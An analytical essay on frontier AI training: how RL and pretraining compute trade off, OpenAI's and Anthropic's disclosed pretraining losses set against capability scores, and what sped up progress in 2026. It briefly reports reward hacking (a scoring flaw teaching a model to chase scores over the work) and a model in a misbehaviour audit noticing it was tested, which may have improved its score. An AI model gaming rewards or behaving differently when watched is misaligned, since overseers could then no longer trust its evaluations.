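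Graded tasks are the other scarce input. AI Futures Project describes a possible "data wall", a ceiling on performance set by the quality of the tasks and the grading. If RL runs on mathematics and code were already near that ceiling in 2025, a larger base model would start closer to it and have less to gain, so larger pretraining and more RL would partly substitute for each other. But developers had hardly used RL on long autonomous tasks at the time, and the ceiling for those was probably much further away. A developer may therefore need new tasks more than new chips to benefit from a better base model.

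Those tasks also have to be scored correctly. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, the simulated settings in which a model attempts graded tasks. In the post on pacing that published Anthropic's losses, Kaplan warns that a scoring flaw in even one environment can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing the work, according to 机器之心. More RL gives such flaws more chances to affect the model.

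A larger model also takes more compute to serve each request after release. Generating a token takes about a third as many operations as training on one, so a model that has generated three times as many tokens as it was trained on has used as much compute in service as in pretraining. A popular product can easily use more than that. Epoch AI doubts that serving compute was the deciding factor for GPT-5, because OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a smaller one. But distillation also takes time, and OpenAI had little of it.

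### How the balance moved

RL's share of training compute soon rose above 1%. AI Futures Project estimates that post-training took around 20% of the compute for DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025. By outside estimates, RL used almost as much compute as pretraining in Grok 4, released that summer. Composer 1.5, a coding model from the software company Cursor, took more compute for RL than for pretraining. A high ratio of RL to pretraining compute is easier to reach with a modest base model and a single speciality, so Composer 1.5 doesn't show that developers should divide compute the same way for a general frontier model.

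Epoch AI cites an estimate that RL compute could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, RL compute that started at 1% of pretraining compute would match it in eight months. Further increases would then be expensive, so Epoch AI did not expect the rapid growth to last much more than a year. In September 2025, it predicted that developers would then return to larger overall training runs, and that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5.

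OpenAI returned to large pretraining runs. 新智元 reports that the company first tested a new approach on a base model code-named Garlic, and that Mark Chen told staff they had solved key problems in pretraining. A larger run called Spud followed in early 2026. 新智元 puts its size at about 4 trillion, apparently meaning parameters, while a comment under *My picture of the present in AI* gives a guess of 6 to 7 trillion, assuming OpenAI designed the model to fit Nvidia's racks. The second figure is closer to an upper limit on practical size than a measurement, and it would double if OpenAI stored each parameter in half a byte.

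OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company trained GPT-6 on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, its first training cluster of that size, according to 3DM's *GPT-6启用了10万个英伟达顶级AI显卡训练 下一代或增至40万* (2026). If each chip sustains 1e15 operations a second, roughly 40% of its peak, 100,000 of them perform about 8.6e24 FLOP a day. At that rate, they would pass tmychow's upper estimate for GPT-4.5, 2.5e26 FLOP, in 29 days.

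Brockman did not say how long the run lasted, and the chips may have been used for RL and other work as well as pretraining. But a company is unlikely to assemble such a cluster for its flagship model and use it for less than a month. The model's rumoured size of about 10 trillion parameters, more than five times the usual estimate for GPT-4, is consistent with this. So Epoch AI's forecast was probably right.

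Epoch AI expected the easy growth in RL to run out, but that may only partly explain why OpenAI moved compute to pretraining. 新智元 attributes the move to competition, saying that OpenAI wanted to catch up with Anthropic's lead in pretraining and that Google's Gemini 3 was the deciding factor. Both pressures could have contributed. Either way, OpenAI continued training its models to reason, so it didn't treat a larger base model as a replacement for RL.

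### The price of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, also seemed to be a move towards larger base models. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that it cost about five times as much as its predecessor and takes this as some evidence that it was about five times larger. If so, an unusually large increase in training compute would explain part of its lead, and Anthropic couldn't repeat such an increase every few months.

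Price is a poor measure of a model's size, though. AI Futures Project thought GPT-4.5 was only about five times larger than GPT-4o, although its output tokens cost 15 times as much. Price can rise faster than size because larger models have to be spread over more chips, which lose time communicating with each other, and because a company short of chips may raise the price to keep demand down. If price rose with size in the same way at Anthropic, a model priced five times higher would be about 2.6 times larger.

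"Larger" is also ambiguous because many frontier models use only some of their parameters for each token. The total determines how much memory a model needs, and the number active determines how many operations each token takes. The commenter under *My picture of the present in AI* guessed that Mythos has about 10 trillion parameters, with perhaps 800 billion active. Another commenter questioned the assumption behind such figures, that frontier models still use about one parameter in eight, as GPT-4 reportedly did. Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses about one in thirty. At that ratio, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have only about 330 billion active and would take far less compute to train than its total suggests.

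### Most 2026 Claude models took under 1e26 FLOP

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the compute behind Claude. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", had each taken less than 1e26 FLOP, and many of them considerably less. Kaplan's post of the same day contains the same statement, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that a follow-up on X clarified that the total includes post-training, so Anthropic is not leaving out a large amount of RL.

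Most of the 2026 Claude models therefore used less than half as much compute for pretraining and RL combined as tmychow estimates GPT-4.5 used for pretraining alone, yet they are far more capable. This makes it hard to attribute frontier models' capabilities mainly to ever larger training runs. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish credits much of the recent improvement to better algorithms.

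Other data make such efficiency plausible. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that between 2023 and 2025 the training compute needed to reach a given capability, including post-training, fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. An older estimate for pretraining alone was a factor of about 3 a year. At a factor of 16, a result that first takes 1e26 FLOP would take about 6e24 a year later. But the MIRI estimate measures the compute needed to match an existing model, often with its outputs to learn from, which is easier than improving on the best model.

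McCandlish's "most" also allows for some very large runs. Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks these exceptions are Mythos, the Fable models and probably Opus 5.5, and that the models under the limit include Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5. If he is right, size may still explain much of the lead that Anthropic's best models have over the rest.

The 1e26 FLOP limit rules out the largest training runs that outsiders had imagined, but a model trained under it can still be large. Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models had about 650 billion active parameters, and after the disclosure he lowered this to about 450 billion, with 60 training tokens per active parameter. That implies 27 trillion tokens and, by the 6ND rule, 7.3e25 FLOP, which is under the limit. If such a model activates one in eight of its parameters, it has 3.6 trillion in total, twice the usual estimate for GPT-4.

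The count also covers only a model's own training. In 2025, Epoch AI asked whether a small model's compute should include the compute used to train a larger model that generated its training data. Nesov suspects that Anthropic trained Opus 4.8 partly on the outputs of the base model behind Mythos. In that case, some of Opus 4.8's ability would come from a much larger run that is not counted in its total.

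Anthropic's budget also shows that a single run's FLOP count reflects little of what a developer spends on compute. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly \$10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and the growth in its annual spending at about fourfold a year since 2023. At the price AI Futures Project assumed for 2025, \$2 billion for 1e27 FLOP, a run of 1e26 FLOP costs about \$200 million, or 2% of that quarter's spending. Much of the rest goes to serving customers, but research also uses compute, including research on the algorithms that make runs cheaper. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for research, because experiments, synthetic data and RL all need it.

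Kaplan goes further and thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 1e26 FLOP in one run, even with no limits on the speed of its research. Anthropic's plans may test this forecast. Nesov guesses that the model whose pretraining Anthropic has postponed to January 2027 will take about 1.5e27 FLOP, 15 times the 1e26 limit. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, but he can't see their figures, so his statement doesn't indicate how much compute OpenAI used for GPT-6.

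## Pretraining loss and capability in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models

Anthropic's compute figures show that the size of a training run is a poor guide to the strength of the base model. Pretraining loss is a better guide. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the company's losses on 22 November 2026, and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's on 4 December. Combined with capability scores, these losses fill three cells of the two-by-two table for frontier models and allow a rough estimate of the fourth.

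### OpenAI's losses

Cotra and Denain describe how OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on the same sample of its own codebase, which it had kept out of their training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. According to *OpenAI又想叫暂停* (苏, 2026), the loss first dropped below 0.8 with the GPT-6 models. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, has a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from the same month has a loss of 0.732.

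Code is easy to predict, so all these losses are low. GPT-4's loss corresponds to choosing among about 2.5 equally likely tokens, and GPT-6.2 Astra's to choosing among 2.1. On geometric average, GPT-6.2 Astra assigns the true token a probability about 16% higher than GPT-4 does.

Pachocki argues that developers' other methods are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from better prediction. *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026), which summarizes his argument, describes prompting, fine-tuning and RL as ways to draw out abilities the base model already has. Pachocki links loss levels to abilities. At 0.99, models could hold a fluent conversation. At 0.91, they could use a chain of thought well, which led to OpenAI's reasoning models. Below 0.8, new abilities appeared in advanced mathematics and computer security, and at about 0.76 a model began solving one open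 mathematical problem after another. Pachocki expects more abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but can't say which.

The entry for GPT-4 implies a form of compounding. If a model's loss must fall to about 0.91 before it can use a chain of thought well, training to reason at length would improve GPT-4 a great deal but GPT-3.5 only a little. That is plausible, since a model that fails every rollout has no successes to learn from. But OpenAI hasn't published a score for GPT-3.5 with o1's RL, and Hugh Zhang's experiment with GPT-2 showed that even a very weak base model can gain from RL on easy problems.

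The rest of the list is weaker evidence. The models with losses below 0.8 also had more RL and longer reasoning than their predecessors, so their results in mathematics can't be attributed to lower loss alone. The list also matches losses to abilities after the fact. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

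### Anthropic's losses and Kaplan's objection

The pretraining loss of Anthropic's models fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, according to 机器之心. It stayed at 0.279 for the next two Sonnet models, then fell to 0.250 with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.237 with Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model.

Each company measured its models on its own code, so although Anthropic's losses look far better than OpenAI's, only the slopes are comparable, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains. Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) adds that the units differ too. Percentages remove the difference in units. Anthropic's loss fell by 15% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's fell by 16% from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, over almost the same period. Even that similarity may be misleading, because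 a larger share of one company's code may be impossible for any model to predict.

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to the limits on loss that Pachocki proposed, partly because loss doesn't measure what RL adds. To show this, Kaplan's post pairs losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the web note *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, AECI uses the same kind of model as the original index but draws on both Anthropic's internal benchmarks and outside ones. The table gives the pairs that 机器之心 reports.

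| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
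| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

"Claude 3.6 Sonnet" is a common name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one, so the table may favour Claude. For models up to early 2025, AECI scores agree well with Epoch AI's public index. Epoch AI gives GPT-4o 128.8, GPT-4.5 137.6, o1 142.7 and o3 147.1, and its scores for the three Sonnet models are also within two points of their AECI scores.

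Models with the same loss can differ greatly in capability. GPT-4o and o3 are 22 points apart at almost the same loss, and the Sonnet models gained 10.5 points without a lower loss. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first, as 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) points out. In 2026, Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points higher than Fable 5 with a loss only 0.002 lower.

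These pairs show that capability depends on more than the base. This is compatible with Pachocki's claim that RL works by using what the base provides, because both would be true if RL adds more to a better base.

Kaplan's post also describes four models of different strength that Anthropic post-trained in the same batch and scored for misbehaviour in an automated audit. 机器之心 gives the scores, where lower is better, as 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan takes this as early evidence that a smarter base generalises better from training in good behaviour. Without scores from before post-training, we can't tell how much each model gained. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested, which may have improved its score.

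### The missing fourth score

GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o3 fill three cells of the two-by-two table. GPT-4.5, which has a better base than GPT-4o and little RL, scores 10 points higher than GPT-4o on AECI. The RL-trained o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o at nearly the same loss. If these gains were additive, a model with a base as good as GPT-4.5's and o3's RL would score 159, which is GPT-4o's 127 plus 10 and 22.

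No public model combines that base with that RL. On Epoch AI's index, the same sum gives 156, plus or minus about four points based on the published error ranges, if the errors are independent.

Two later models come close to providing the missing comparison at a heavier level of RL. Mowshowitz observes from OpenAI's chart that GPT-5.2's loss is close to GPT-4's, and that GPT-5.5's is similar to GPT-4.5's. This suggests, incidentally, that GPT-5.5 had a newer or better base than GPT-4o's. Both later models have heavy RL, so the gap between them is an estimate of what the better base was worth once RL was heavy. If the gains compound, that gap should be larger than the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. All four models have scores on Epoch AI's index:

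| | Little RL | Heavy RL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss near GPT-4's | GPT-4o: 128.8 | GPT-5.2: 153.3 | 24.5 |
| Loss near GPT-4.5's | GPT-4.5: 137.6 | GPT-5.5: 158.7 | 21.0 |
| Gain from the better base | 8.8 | 5.4 | |

The 5.4-point gap is smaller than the 8.8 points between the older models and well below the 10 points on AECI. The Pro versions of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, which use more inference compute, are 6.6 points apart. On this index, the two kinds of scaling show no sign of compounding and may partly substitute for each other.

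The interaction is −3.5 points, with a 90% range of roughly −8.5 to +1.5 if the four errors are independent. That range includes zero, so the gains could be purely additive.

Progress in RL between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 further weakens the case for compounding. From o1 in December 2024 to GPT-5.2 a year later, OpenAI's score rose by almost 11 points while the loss of its base models barely changed. GPT-5.5 came out about four and a half months after GPT-5.2. At the same rate, better post-training and longer reasoning would have added about four points in that time, so the better base model would account for less than two points of GPT-5.5's gain.

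Comparing o3 with GPT-6.2 Astra gives a rougher check, but over a much larger fall in loss. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and AECI rose by 10 points. At that rate, GPT-6.2 Astra's better base would add 50 points to o3's score, so GPT-6.2 Astra would score 199 even with no more RL than o3. It scored 176.4. Either a given fall in loss adds fewer points at lower losses, or a better base adds less when RL is heavy, or part of GPT-4.5's lead over GPT-4o did not come from its base.

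Pretraining and reinforcement learning may partly substitute for each other. One reason is that a better base model can do in one step what a weaker one does with long reasoning. According to 机器之心, OpenAI found that models could complete more tasks without a chain of thought as their loss fell. A model trained to reason at length may therefore already have some of the benefit of a better base model.

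### What else changed between the models

These comparisons are uncontrolled, because GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 differ in their RL tasks, training data and other post-training as well as in their loss. OpenAI may have had more time to adapt its RL to the older base, or may have set the two models to reason for different lengths of time. Either could hide an advantage of the better base.

The comparisons with little RL have the same problem. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 both score 137.5 on Epoch AI's index. If the released o3 was built on GPT-4.1, as AI Futures Project inferred, then GPT-4.1's base had a loss of about 0.902. OpenAI would then have gained nearly nine points over GPT-4o with almost no improvement in loss. Some of GPT-4.5's lead over GPT-4o might also have come from better post-training, in which case its base contributed less than it appears. But GPT-4.5's less mature post-training may instead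 have narrowed its lead.

The same inference changes the estimate of RL's effect. o3's reasoning training and longer thinking added 9.5 points on the public index when measured from GPT-4.1, compared with 18 when measured from GPT-4o. The 22 points on the AECI scale are therefore best read as the effect of everything that changed after pretraining between May 2024 and April 2025.

The choice of scale matters even more. The index has no natural unit, so an interaction that is slightly negative in index points can be strongly positive when measured by the work a model can do. When the index launched, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still holds, and GPT-4o's horizon is set to 1, then GPT-4.5's is 3.4, GPT-5.2's is 30 and GPT-5.5's is 63. On this scale, RL adds 29 units to the weaker base, GPT-4o, and 59 to the stronger one, GPT-4.5, so the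 gains compound strongly.

These horizons are estimates from an old rule of thumb that may no longer hold, but they use the same four scores as the table. A developer who cares about the length of tasks a model can finish could reasonably conclude that the better base made RL about twice as valuable, while one who tracks points on the index would see no such effect.

Anthropic's figures are even less decisive. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 went through post-training in the same batch, so comparing them is fairer than comparing most pairs. Fable 5.2's loss is 0.006 lower and its AECI is 2 points higher, or about 3.3 points for each 0.01 of loss. Before heavy RL, Claude 3 Opus had a loss of 0.295 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 0.279, and they are 3.5 points apart on Epoch AI's index, or 2.2 points for each 0.01. The higher rate for the newer pair looks like slight compounding, but the two rates come from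 different indices, and the 90% range for Claude 3 Opus's score alone runs from 4.4 points below the score to 2.4 above.

### Models with public weights

Models with downloadable weights are easier to study because outsiders can measure their loss. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 such reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on text newer than any of the models' training data and adjusted it for differences in tokenizers. Ivanov then fitted a formula that predicts the finished model's score on the Epoch index from its base model's loss and its release date.

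At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% range of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress would have happened without better base models. Release date is a proxy for everything else that improved over time, including RL, longer reasoning, training on stronger models' outputs and perhaps tuning to the benchmarks, so RL alone contributed less than 6.9 points a year.

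The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. It adds a term for loss to a term for date, so it assumes additive gains on the index. This assumption describes these models fairly well, but Ivanov didn't report a version in which the yearly gain could depend on the base. With 19 models from several companies, a modest interaction would be hard to detect anyway.

Pairs of open models that share a base provide another rough test. On Epoch AI's index, DeepSeek's V3 scored 133.1 and R1, the reasoning model built on it, scored 139.7, a gain of 6.6 points. The July 2025 instruction-following version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored 139.0 and its thinking version 144.8, a gain of 5.7. Moonshot's Kimi K2 scored 140.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking 146.1, a gain of 5.5.

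The models that started higher gained slightly less, but the differences are much smaller than the errors. The more recent starting models had probably already had more RL, which would leave less for the reasoning version to add. These pairs are therefore compatible with additive gains on the index and make strong compounding there unlikely for models of this kind.

### Doubts about the loss data

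These comparisons are valid only if the losses measure the base models fairly. OpenAI admits that its test set is small, as Mowshowitz notes. Every model was tested on the same text, so the effect of an unusually easy or hard sample would largely cancel out when the losses are compared. But a small sample may still suit one model better than another. The 0.002 difference between GPT-4o and o3 could easily be chance. The 0.028 difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 is more likely to be real, though OpenAI published its figures without error ranges.

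A change of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, may also distort the chart. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one tokenizer and GPT-4o a newer one, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the change. Suppose GPT-4's tokenizer divides a file into 1,000 tokens and the model has a loss of 0.91 per token, for a total of 910. If a newer tokenizer divides the same file into 950 tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well has a loss of 910/950, or 0.96 per token. Without a correction, the chart would understate the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. The comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-4.5 avoids this problem if both used the newer tokenizer.

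Toby Ord raised a more serious concern, that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be an artefact of how the company measured it. He pointed out that the test text is code, and that developers have been training recent models with more focus on code. A model trained on more code will predict code better even if it hasn't improved at anything else. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve but accepts that it might.

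This concern affects the two-by-two test. GPT-5.5 may have matched GPT-4.5's loss on code with a smaller base that had seen more code. Its loss on other text might be clearly higher. If so, the better base in the heavy-RL column would be weaker than it looks, and the 5.4-point gap would understate what GPT-4.5's base could have contributed.

Ivanov tested the concern on open models by measuring loss separately on code, web text and a mixture of other material. The three measures agreed closely, and the choice among them hardly changed the result. This supports using code as the test text, although OpenAI may have changed its training data more than the open developers did.

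Loss can also change for reasons that have little to do with a model's capability. Developers usually make smaller adjustments to the model towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. According to 机器之心's account, Kaplan warns that a developer could change this schedule, or add other training goals, and end up with a worse loss but an equally good model after RL. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss on ordinary text would be infinite, because it gives zero probability to tokens that occur there, yet it could be as capable as any other model.

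Nobody knows how much of OpenAI's code is unpredictable in principle, or therefore how much progress a fall of 0.028 in loss represents. GPT-4.5 closed 7% of the gap between GPT-4o's loss and the minimum possible loss if that minimum is 0.50, and 14% if it is 0.70. Pachocki acknowledges this uncertainty and suggests that small falls may bring large gains in intelligence as models approach the minimum, according to 杨. The AECI scores don't show this effect so far, since GPT-6.2 Astra gained fewer points per unit of loss reduction than GPT-4.5 did.

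### GPT-4.5 in the light of the loss figures

Pretraining was still lowering loss in February 2025, when some of GPT-4.5's critics claimed it had stopped working. OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, according to Cotra and Denain's fit, and GPT-4.5's was 0.028 lower than that of GPT-4o, released nine months earlier. Ten months after GPT-4.5's launch, GPT-5.2's base still had a higher loss than GPT-4.5. The later fall to 0.761 confirms that larger or better pretraining could still reduce loss substantially. Raschka, who had argued in 2025 that pretraining was merely boring, not plateauing, cites the chart as support.

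The lower loss came with a substantial gain in capability. GPT-4.5 scored 8.8 points above the first GPT-4o on the public index, while the best models without reasoning training were improving by about 6 points a year, according to Epoch AI.

The figures support the critics on value for money, and RL was plainly a better purchase than larger pretraining in 2025. The much cheaper GPT-4.1 matched GPT-4.5's index score within seven weeks. The small reasoning model o3-mini, released a month before GPT-4.5, scored about four points higher. OpenAI's models gained 27 points from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 with almost no change in loss, and Mowshowitz attributes this progress almost entirely to post-training and the move to reasoning models.

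But the figures also suggest that GPT-4.5, which had no reasoning training, was a poor guide to how capable its base could become with RL. If the gains from pretraining and RL simply add, the same base with o3's RL would have scored about 156 on the public index. Subtracting the full 3.5 points of possible substitution still gives about 152, which is above GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 and close to GPT-5.2's 153 that December. The estimate is uncertain by several points, and OpenAI probably lacked the time to run RL at that scale on so large a model. Even so, it implies that in early 2025 OpenAI had a base that could have supported a model about as good as its best at the end of the year.

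## What sped up progress in 2026 and what it means for forecasts

The loss of OpenAI's released models also began to fall much faster in February 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, writing for METR, fitted two joined straight lines to the losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A forecast for 2027 depends on what caused the change and whether the cause will last.

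### How sharp the break was

The factor of seven depends on how we draw the trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten. The earlier line is nearly flat partly because most models from that period, except GPT-4.5, had about the same loss as GPT-4. The lowest loss reached so far fell by about 0.11 between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and by another 0.115 between GPT-4.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra 21 months later. By this measure, the pace rose by a factor of less than two.

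Anthropic's curve bends less sharply. Its loss fell by about 7% a year from Claude 1 to Claude Mythos Preview, and by about 9% a year from there to Claude Fable 5.2. Including the company's unreleased model from November 2026 would raise the second figure to about 16%. Techkoll reports that METR also sees Anthropic's loss falling faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than at OpenAI, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

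METR found no break in the trend of either the Epoch Capabilities Index or its own METR Capability Index at the time when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster. In a research note of 5 December, three METR researchers offered a possible reason. Models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, and a model that gets better at this can score higher even if its base model has hardly changed. How much of the progress in OpenAI's models came from better base models and how much from better use of output tokens has varied over time. Both indexes let models use output tokens flexibly, so their trends could stay steady even if progress shifted from one source to the other.

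METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format that gets less review than its reports. The hypothesis fits the earlier history well, since OpenAI's scores rose by 27 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 with almost no change in loss. Scoring all the models without a chain of thought would be one way to test it. If METR is right, those scores should start rising faster in 2026, when the trend in loss also changes.

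The lack of a break in the index's trend also bears on compounding. If a better base model made RL worth more index points, faster pretraining should have made the index rise faster, as long as RL kept up its pace. Either RL was slowing down at the same time, or a better base adds less once a model gets a lot of RL, or the effect came later. The last possibility has had too little attention. GPT-5.5 scored 158.7 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4 on Anthropic's version about seven months later. If the two indexes still agree at that level, OpenAI was gaining roughly 30 points a year, compared with 11 in the year before GPT-5.2. Two scores from different indexes are weak evidence, but they make it unsafe to assume that faster pretraining had no effect on capabilities.

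### A backlog of pretraining research

The simplest explanation for the break is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that public information explains most of the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years before Spud, its large run of early 2026, which Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The run's date, around March, matches the bend in METR's chart.

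gw also suggests a "compute overhang", meaning that OpenAI had acquired far more chips than its earlier pretraining runs had used. Once the technical problems were solved, the company could enlarge its runs several times in quick succession. gw infers that five or six months separated Spud from the base of GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three to four months, so there was time for another. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it the "null hypothesis to beat" and faults METR's analysis for leaving it out.

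Anthropic's figures support this view. OpenAI's loss fell by 16% from mid-2024 to November 2026, and Anthropic's fell by 15%. If those percentages are roughly comparable, OpenAI ended up about where steadier progress would have taken it, and much of the bend comes from the earlier flat stretch.

A backlog should run out, but there was little sign of that by November. OpenAI's unreleased model has a loss of 0.732, which is 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra's and as large a step as the one from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5. METR left this model out of its fit, so it isn't the reason the line is steep. A backlog at OpenAI also can't explain why Anthropic's loss may have started to fall faster. Catching up probably explains much of OpenAI's bend, but perhaps not all of it.

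### Compute and data

Larger runs must have contributed too, but compute alone is unlikely to explain the fall in loss. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, a tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the loss above the floor. Nobody knows the floor for OpenAI's code. If it is 0.50, going from GPT-4.5's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's would take about 8 times the compute, and if it is 0.70, about 350 times. Even 8 times tmychow's estimates of GPT-4.5's compute would take 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips six or seven months. This is a rough extrapolation from small models trained on web text, but it suggests that better methods or data also helped lower the loss.

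OpenAI could narrow the range by publishing how much compute it used to train each base model. Raschka asked for the same chart with training FLOP instead of dates. If the points fell on one smooth curve, larger runs would explain the break. If the recent models lay well below the curve of the older ones, efficiency would have improved. The end date of each pretraining run would also help, because a company can hold a finished base model for months before releasing a product built on it.

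In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested how much of that efficiency comes from data. They took one public model recipe and one public body of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They then trained models on combinations of the two, such as an old recipe with new text, using up to 1e19 FLOP. Because the training text varied, they compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of by loss.

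At 1e19 FLOP, the newer data made training 12.0 times more efficient and the newer recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or a little less than a doubling each year. The two kinds of improvement hardly interacted. A purely additive formula explained 88% of the variation in scores, so a new recipe helped about as much with old text as with new. (Both belong to pretraining, so this is not evidence about how pretraining and RL interact.)

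The experiment used about a ten-millionth of the compute of a 1e26 FLOP run. The best model at that budget has around 300 million parameters, by the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Patel and Han give reasons to expect a different balance between data quality and quantity at the frontier. A small model has little capacity, so it gains a lot from careful filtering, but a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Heavy filtering also leaves less text, so a developer has to train on it repeatedly, which tends to make the model worse.

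The comparison also undervalues better recipes. Patel and Han think the recipes mainly helped by making large runs possible, by keeping training stable and fitting it into memory. Small runs don't need those improvements, so testing them at small scale can't show their value.

Their data end in 2025 and include no test of synthetic text, which developers now use widely. The experiment therefore makes better data a plausible cause of the 2026 speed-up but doesn't show that it was one. As Ord worried, part of the fall on OpenAI's chart could also come simply from more code in the training text.

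### AI's help with research

Better data and better recipes come from research, which AI may have sped up. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

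METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Its main measure was AECI, where scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

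METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace of progress had exactly doubled, it would be 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR also thought that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025.

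The estimate of the speed-up is much firmer than the estimate of AI's share in it. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't follow the reasoning from the first estimate to the second. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

The public AECI scores are consistent with several explanations. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's chart with different trend lines. One version has a jump at Claude Mythos Preview, then a slope about 1.6 times the earlier one. The jump could reflect an unusually large model, in which case only the steeper slope would need another explanation.

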